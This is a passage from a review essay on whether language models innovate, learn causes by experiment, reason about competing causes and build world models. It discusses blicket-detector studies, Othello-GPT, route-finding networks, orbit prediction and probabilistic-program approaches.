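| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

The oldest GPT model in the table, text-davinci-003, scored far below the 33% expected from guessing, so it evidently tended to choose the associated object. GPT-4 scored only about nine points below the children. Yiu and colleagues took the results to suggest that learning from large amounts of text may not be enough for innovation. They acknowledged that GPT-4 had also learned from images and human feedback, so they couldn't tell which part of its training had helped.

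In *Exploring Causal and Compositional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) made the test harder by adding a second associated object. In one of their 20 new problems, the solver has to carry water without a glass and can choose a plate, a fork, a swimming cap or an irrelevant object. Gjerde and colleagues argue that this takes both abilities that Lake and colleagues emphasised in 2016. The solver needs compositional reasoning to break a swimming cap down into properties such as being flexible and waterproof, and causal reasoning to work out which of these matter for carrying water.

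A hundred British adults chose the right object 85.8% of the time. Averaged over all their test runs, GPT-3.5 scored 38.7% and GPT-4o 74.5%. When GPT-4o first assessed each option in writing, it scored 85.0%, close to the human score and about 12 points higher than when it had to name an object immediately. The same prompt improved GPT-3.5's score by only about nine points. GPT-3.5's written assessments often mentioned the relevant property but failed to apply it. For instance, it rejected the swimming cap because caps keep water out, whereas GPT-4o wrote that an inverted cap could hold water.

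This result undermines the claim that models can't find new uses for familiar objects, at least when they choose from a short list. It doesn't show that they do it the way people do. Of the human participants, 65% said they pictured the scene and only 23% said they reasoned about properties. Some training text might describe similar substitutions, but recall is unlikely to explain the results on all 20 problems. The mathematical proofs of 2026 also count as innovation in an ordinary sense, although they required no contact with the physical world.

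### Finding causes by acting

Developmental psychologists use a "blicket detector" to study how children discover causes. The machine lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. It can be set to respond to any blicket (an OR rule) or only to a combination (an AND rule). Yiu and colleagues report that even four-year-olds discovered how such a machine worked by trying things out. When the researchers described the children's tests to ChatGPT and two Google models, PaLM and LaMDA, the models failed to infer the right kind of rule. Some of them cited the researchers' own articles on blickets, so the task was in their training data despite the invented word.

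Those models had to learn from tests someone else had chosen, which is difficult for people too. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) let adults and models choose their own tests on a similar machine with four objects, two of which were causes. With 16 possible sets of causes and two possible rules, the solver starts with 32 hypotheses. Under an OR rule, an object that lights the machine by itself is certainly a cause. If two objects light it together, either might have been enough alone, so identifying an AND rule takes more tests.

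The table shows how often each group found both the rule and the exact set of causes.

| | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
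| DeepSeek chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Samiei and colleagues emphasise that models remain behind the best people on AND rules, but they define the best people as those who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-5 was more accurate than the adults overall, and in its successful AND trials it used slightly fewer tests (10.4 on average, against 11.2). Its 24 trials repeat only six arrangements of causes, so the size of its lead is uncertain. AND rules were much harder than OR rules for the weaker models. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes an earlier study that found the same preference for OR rules in language agents, and compares it to a known bias in adults.

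Another 102 adults each watched the tests of someone in the first group. Under the AND rule, they identified the causes 45% of the time, compared with 69% for those who chose their own tests. People in a third group proposed tests but saw the results of somebody else's, and only 12% succeeded. People also learn causes poorly from tests they didn't choose, so the earlier models' failure with the children's data isn't a fair measure of how the models differ from adults.

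A task with four objects and two possible rules is very small. The ARC-AGI-3 games are a harder test of learning by acting, and the best models now need fewer moves in them than a typical person.

### Competing causes and causes nobody mentions

Some of the clearest remaining differences between people and models appear in questions without a single correct number. Dettki and her co-authors, who include Brenden Lake, took such questions from an experiment with 48 students. In one, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high socioeconomic mobility. If a society has high mobility, how likely is it to be highly urbanised, on a scale from 0 to 100?

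If the causes are C₁ and C₂ and the effect is E, two patterns should appear in the answers whatever probabilities someone assumes. Without information about E, learning about one cause shouldn't change the estimate of the other, since they are independent. In the second pattern, called explaining away, learning that C₂ is present should lower the estimate of C₁ once E is known to have occurred, because C₂ already accounts for E.

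People did not treat the causes as fully independent. They judged one cause more likely when the other was present, and they showed only weak explaining away. GPT-3.5 made the first mistake more strongly than people did and got explaining away backwards. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro all treated the causes as independent, but none fully showed explaining away. On that test, Claude's estimate of one cause rose when it was told the other was present.

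Later models mostly do better than people by this standard. In *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025), 27 of 30 models explained causes away, 24 of them more strongly than people. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) replaced the variables with random strings of characters and added irrelevant text. The irrelevant text weakened explaining away in many models, but having the models write out their reasoning largely restored it. The models can't have succeeded with random strings by recalling facts about cities or religion.

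It is less clear that people are reasoning badly. Dettki, Wu and Rehder describe the answers with the formula

P(E | C₁, C₂) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m)^(C₁ + C₂),

where C₁ and C₂ are 1 if the cause is present and 0 if not, m is the strength of each cause, and b is the probability that something unmentioned produces the effect. (They allow the two strengths to differ.) Suppose each cause is present half the time. If m is 0.8 and b is 0, learning that C₂ is present instead of absent lowers the probability of C₁ from 100% to about 55%. If m is 0.5 and b is 0.3, it lowers it only from 68% to 56%. The experiment doesn't specify these values, so someone who expects other causes to be at work should explain away less. This could justify people's weak explaining away, but not their belief that independent causes go together.

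Most models treated the stated causes as nearly sufficient to produce the effect and gave little weight to other causes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did this most strongly. This helps in a puzzle that lists every cause. But a doctor who reasoned this way would too quickly dismiss a second illness after finding a first, and would be too confident that a patient with neither of two listed causes could not have the symptom.

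## World models inside networks and in written programs

Researchers use records of board games to test whether a network that learns to predict sequences also learns a world model, meaning an internal representation of things, their states and how they change. These records list the moves but not the resulting positions, so a reader has to work out where the pieces are to know which moves are legal next.

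### The board in Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The network, Othello-GPT, received each move as one of 60 tokens and never saw a board or the rules. After it trained on 20 million random legal games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible first moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network can't simply have memorised the games.

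They then trained probes to predict the contents of each square from the network's activations. Linear probes, the simplest kind, got at least 20% of squares wrong. More flexible probes got 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

A flexible probe might reconstruct the board from traces of the moves, so Li and colleagues also edited the activations. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a different colour on one square, let the computation continue, and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The new predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game can produce. This is strong evidence that the network computes its moves from its representation of the board, because it could not have learned what to do in those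 positions from any game in the training data.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed why the linear probes had failed. The network represents a disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player at each turn, so a disc that stays black keeps switching between the two. With these labels, linear probes could read the board, and adding or subtracting a vector was enough to change the predicted moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all of them learned the layout of the board in similar ways.

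Prediction alone can therefore produce a world model that a network uses. But Othello has a few exact rules, and the network saw millions of games. Evidence from ordinary language is weaker. In 2021, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas fine-tuned two language models on artificial tasks in English and found that the models' activations encoded, at least weakly, the state of the world described. A correct answer about where an object is doesn't prove that a model kept track of it. The models that Tang and colleagues tested collected the relevant facts only once they reached the question.

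### Good directions from an incoherent map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that good predictions can be weak evidence of a world model. Suppose two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A program that ignores the game and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

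They therefore propose two stricter tests. In the compression test, two different sequences lead to the same state, and the network should allow the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the sequences lead to different states, and the network should recognise continuations that are possible from one state but not the other.

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to networks that had learned to give directions in Manhattan. Each training sequence named a start and a destination, then listed turns such as "north" and "east". In one version, the starts and destinations came from real taxi rides. One network learned from the shortest routes and another from random walks through the streets. They also tested how well the networks handled detours by sometimes replacing the turn a network had chosen with another legal one.

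| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Compression test | 10% | 50% |
| Distinction test (share of distinguishing continuations found) | 20% | 100% |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes with 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes with 10% of turns replaced | 8% | 100% |
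| Valid routes with 75% of turns replaced | 0% | 74% |

The first network found the shortest route between new pairs of places 97% of the time, but it could hardly recover from a detour. When each step had a 1% chance of a detour, it succeeded 69% of the time. Its training routes averaged about 40 steps, and about 67% (0.99⁴⁰) of routes that long would have no detours, so its success rate is close to what we would expect if almost every detour made it fail. Theorems showing that agents competent at many goals must contain a world model don't conflict with this result, because a network this fragile doesn't meet that condition.

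The network trained on random walks was far more robust, but it still failed half of the compression tests. These tests are strict, since a pair of routes fails if the network allows even one continuation after the first that it rules out after the second. But Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by this network's directions, and it contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When they added random errors to correct directions at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors can't explain the network's map.

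Training data made the same difference in Othello. A network trained on random games did well on both tests and kept making legal moves after it was forced to change a move, while one trained on championship games did poorly on both tests and failed at the first forced change. Good play and shortest routes leave out most of the states that the rules allow, so the training data contain little about those states. Text that people write for a purpose is probably more like championship games than random ones in this respect.

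Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, GPT-4 accepted the same further clues after both sets only 21% of the time. The best of the eight models scored 53%. None of them was a reasoning model, so the scores may not be a good guide to models from late 2026.

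### Orbits without gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with his law of gravitation, which also applies to problems unrelated to orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits learns anything like that law.

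They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is the maximum. They then fine-tuned it to output the force on a planet, which for masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r².

The fine-tuned network predicted the forces poorly. A program that searches for simple formulas fitted a different law to the network's predictions for each of five samples of solar systems. One law was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The same program recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple comparison model that was given the true positions, velocities and masses.

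This method tests what a network learns easily next, while a probe tests only what its activations contain. A network with the right world model should need few examples to learn a new quantity that depends on the state of that world, and it should give the same answer whenever the state is the same.

Vafa and colleagues applied the method to Othello by fine-tuning a network to draw the board after a series of moves. The network often put discs of the wrong colour on some squares, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. They conclude that the network recovers "enough of" the board to find the legal moves. If two positions allow the same next moves, the network doesn't need to tell them apart to predict the next move, though it may need to for later moves. This suggests that a network can predict almost perfectly using a collection of local rules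 that don't form a single consistent picture of the board.

Still, what the network had learned was useful for other tasks. A transformer that had already learned to predict moves reached 96% accuracy when trained to identify which colour had more discs, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch. But in the tests with small sets of examples, the pretrained transformer was no better than the untrained one at treating identical boards alike, and it was worse at telling different boards apart. A transformer can therefore score low on such a test even if it has learned a good deal about the board.

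The researchers also tested three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each received 450 positions of a planet and the forces at ten of them, with the forces labelled only as "outcomes", and had to fill in the rest. The masses don't change within one solar system, so the force times the squared distance is constant. For example, a force of 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ at a squared distance of 728.3 gives a product of 0.0212, so the force at a squared distance of 656.5 is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Most of the models' answers were poor. The models had surely read about Newton's law, so the test shows that they didn't recognise where it applied, which is different from not having learned it. The test covered only five solar systems.

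In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame much of the orbit network's failure on its design. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and before training, the tokens for neighbouring positions were no more closely related than any others. Even after training, its representation of space was too distorted to give the reliable distances it needed to compute the force. Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

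What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they could see. With 100 positions, probes could read the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (an R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the force was almost perfectly readable (0.999) and the ellipse less so. Newton's laws explain why. If h is a short time step and a is the acceleration that gravity causes, then

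r(t + h) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − h) + h²a(t).

The network already has both positions on the right-hand side, so it only has to compute the acceleration. A network that receives 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve, which also gave more accurate predictions.

This shows that ordinary transformers can represent the force. But the researchers had to limit the network to two positions, and they chose that number because they knew the form of Newton's laws. They relied on probes and did not repeat Vafa and colleagues' test of whether the network could apply the force to a new task. The network that fitted ellipses also had a coherent model, but not the kind critics ask for. An ellipse describes where the planet will go, but it can't be used to predict what would happen if the sun suddenly became heavier.

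### Writing the model down

Joshua Tenenbaum, a co-author of both central papers, argues in his *Daedalus* essay *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026) that intelligence begins with the ability to model the world and that language later extends it. He would therefore use language models to handle language and leave the reasoning to explicit models of the situation.

He motivates this with examples of how uneven language models' abilities are. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored as high as the top 0.1% of American students on the AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, but couldn't play noughts and crosses successfully. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the AIME but less than 75% on a contest for children in third and fourth grade. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, but these examples do show that one excellent score is a poor guide to a model's other abilities.

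Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023), in *From Word Models to World Models*, call the approach rational meaning construction. Their simplest example is a tug-of-war tournament. The researchers wrote a probabilistic program, which is a program that makes random choices and so describes many possible worlds. It gives each player a strength, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 20, and a degree of laziness that determines how often they don't pull with full strength. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, then translated sentences about the matches. "Josh won against Lio" becomes, in essence,

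(condition (won-against '(josh) '(lio))),

and a question about whether Gabe would beat Josh becomes a query in the same notation. The software simulates tournaments, discards those that contradict the stated results, and counts how often Gabe wins in the rest. After Josh had beaten Lio, Alex and then both together, it gave Gabe, about whom it knew nothing, a 23.9% chance. If Gabe then wins anyway, the program's estimate of Gabe's strength depends on whether Josh is often lazy. A lazy Josh makes the win less impressive.

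In this version, people had to write the model of the tournament in advance, so it couldn't deal with an injury or a change in the weather. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) had the language model write that part too, in a system they call a model synthesis architecture. Suppose the system is told that Val and Gale lost a canoe race to Sam and Kay. The language model first translates this result and the question into code that refers to functions, such as "lost", that haven't been defined yet. It then describes relevant background in English, for example that stronger athletes tend to row faster, and lists which variables depend on which. Finally, it writes a program that defines the missing functions. At most stages it produces several candidates, and another call to the model picks the best.

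A much simpler program than theirs shows how the answer is calculated. Let each rower be strong, with speed 2, or weak, with speed 1, with equal probability. The pair with the higher total speed wins, and a coin toss decides ties. In 1,600 simulated races, Sam and Kay win about 800. We discard the others because we know that Sam and Kay won. Sam is strong in about 550 of the remaining 800, so the probability that he is strong rises from 50% to 69%. Suppose we then learn that Sam had an energy drink that adds 1 to his speed. Running the program again with the drink included lowers the probability to 58%, because the drink explains part of the victory.

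Wong and colleagues compared the architecture with people's judgements about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. The last of three experiments added new details supplied by other participants, such as a pulled muscle or an energy drink. Llama-3.1-70B wrote the architecture's programs and also answered the questions by itself, with and without a chain of thought. The architecture's answers generally matched people's about as well as one half of the participants matched the other. It had no clear advantage over the language model alone in the biathlon, but a large one when there were new details. The language model alone tended to give surprising results too much weight. After a fast rower lost once to a slower one, for instance, it might no longer rate the fast rower as faster, despite all the other results.

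### Falling blocks

Tenenbaum's other main example is intuitive physics. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, in *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (preprint 2023, published 2025), tested models that accept images as well as text. According to Tenenbaum, these models could name the colours of blocks in a picture but struggled to match people's judgements about whether the stack was stable. The kind of physics simulator that Lake and colleagues favoured matches those judgements closely. Without further training, it also predicts how people will answer when asked whether more red or yellow blocks would fall to the floor if someone bumped the table they were on.

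Cedegao Zhang, Tenenbaum and others then replaced the pictures with descriptions such as "a tall stack of red blocks". A language model turned each description into code for a simulation, and they averaged the results over several translations and runs. The predictions matched people's judgements almost as well as the picture-based simulator's predictions had.

Tenenbaum contrasts this success with the vision-language models' failure, but the tasks also differed. The vision-language models had to work out the arrangement of the blocks from an image, while the other system received it in words and had a ready-made physics simulator. The results show that a simulator helps, but they don't show that a network couldn't learn the task without one. They also measure agreement with people's judgments about falling blocks, which can be wrong.

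### Who builds the model?

Tenenbaum calls this work preliminary and says that in each domain where the models predict human reasoning well, scientists wrote at least part of the code. This is partly true even of the canoe races, because the prompts contained example programs for the other two sports. Those sports have a similar structure, so the language model could adapt the examples. The system also had trouble modeling a pulled muscle as affecting only later matches until the researchers gave it a library of functions for reasoning about time. The comparison included only one language model, Llama-3.1-70B from 2024, which also wrote the architecture's programs. Wong and colleagues say that future work should include leading reasoning models.

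The language model does much of the modelling, which is a harder problem for Tenenbaum's division of labour. It picks out effort and injuries as relevant, proposes what causes what, and writes this as a program. The software that runs the program only works out the consequences. If a system trained mainly on text can do all this, it contains a good deal of causal knowledge in a usable form but lacks a reliable way to calculate with it. Wong and colleagues interpret their results similarly, suggesting that language models are better at retrieving relevant knowledge than at combining it coherently.

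General models can now write and test their own programs to model a new situation. GPT-6 Astra did this for a game in ARC-AGI-3, although nobody had given it a program for a similar one. This supports Tenenbaum's view that explicit models are useful for reasoning about new situations, but it counts against the idea that engineers have to restrict the language model to translation and build the rest of the system around it. Tenenbaum expects coding agents such as Claude Code to reduce the time needed to program a Bayesian model from weeks to a day or less.

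Such a program can be considered part of the learner or part of the added machinery, depending on what one wants to explain. The network learned to write the program, but an ordinary computer executes it, and the execution produces the consistency. To find out how much the program contributes, researchers could test one current model on the same new situations under four conditions: answering directly, reasoning at length in words, writing and running whatever code it likes, and working inside the synthesis architecture. If the model did as well with free use of code as in the architecture, the fixed sequence of stages would be unnecessary. If it did as well by reasoning in words alone, the program would be unnecessary too.
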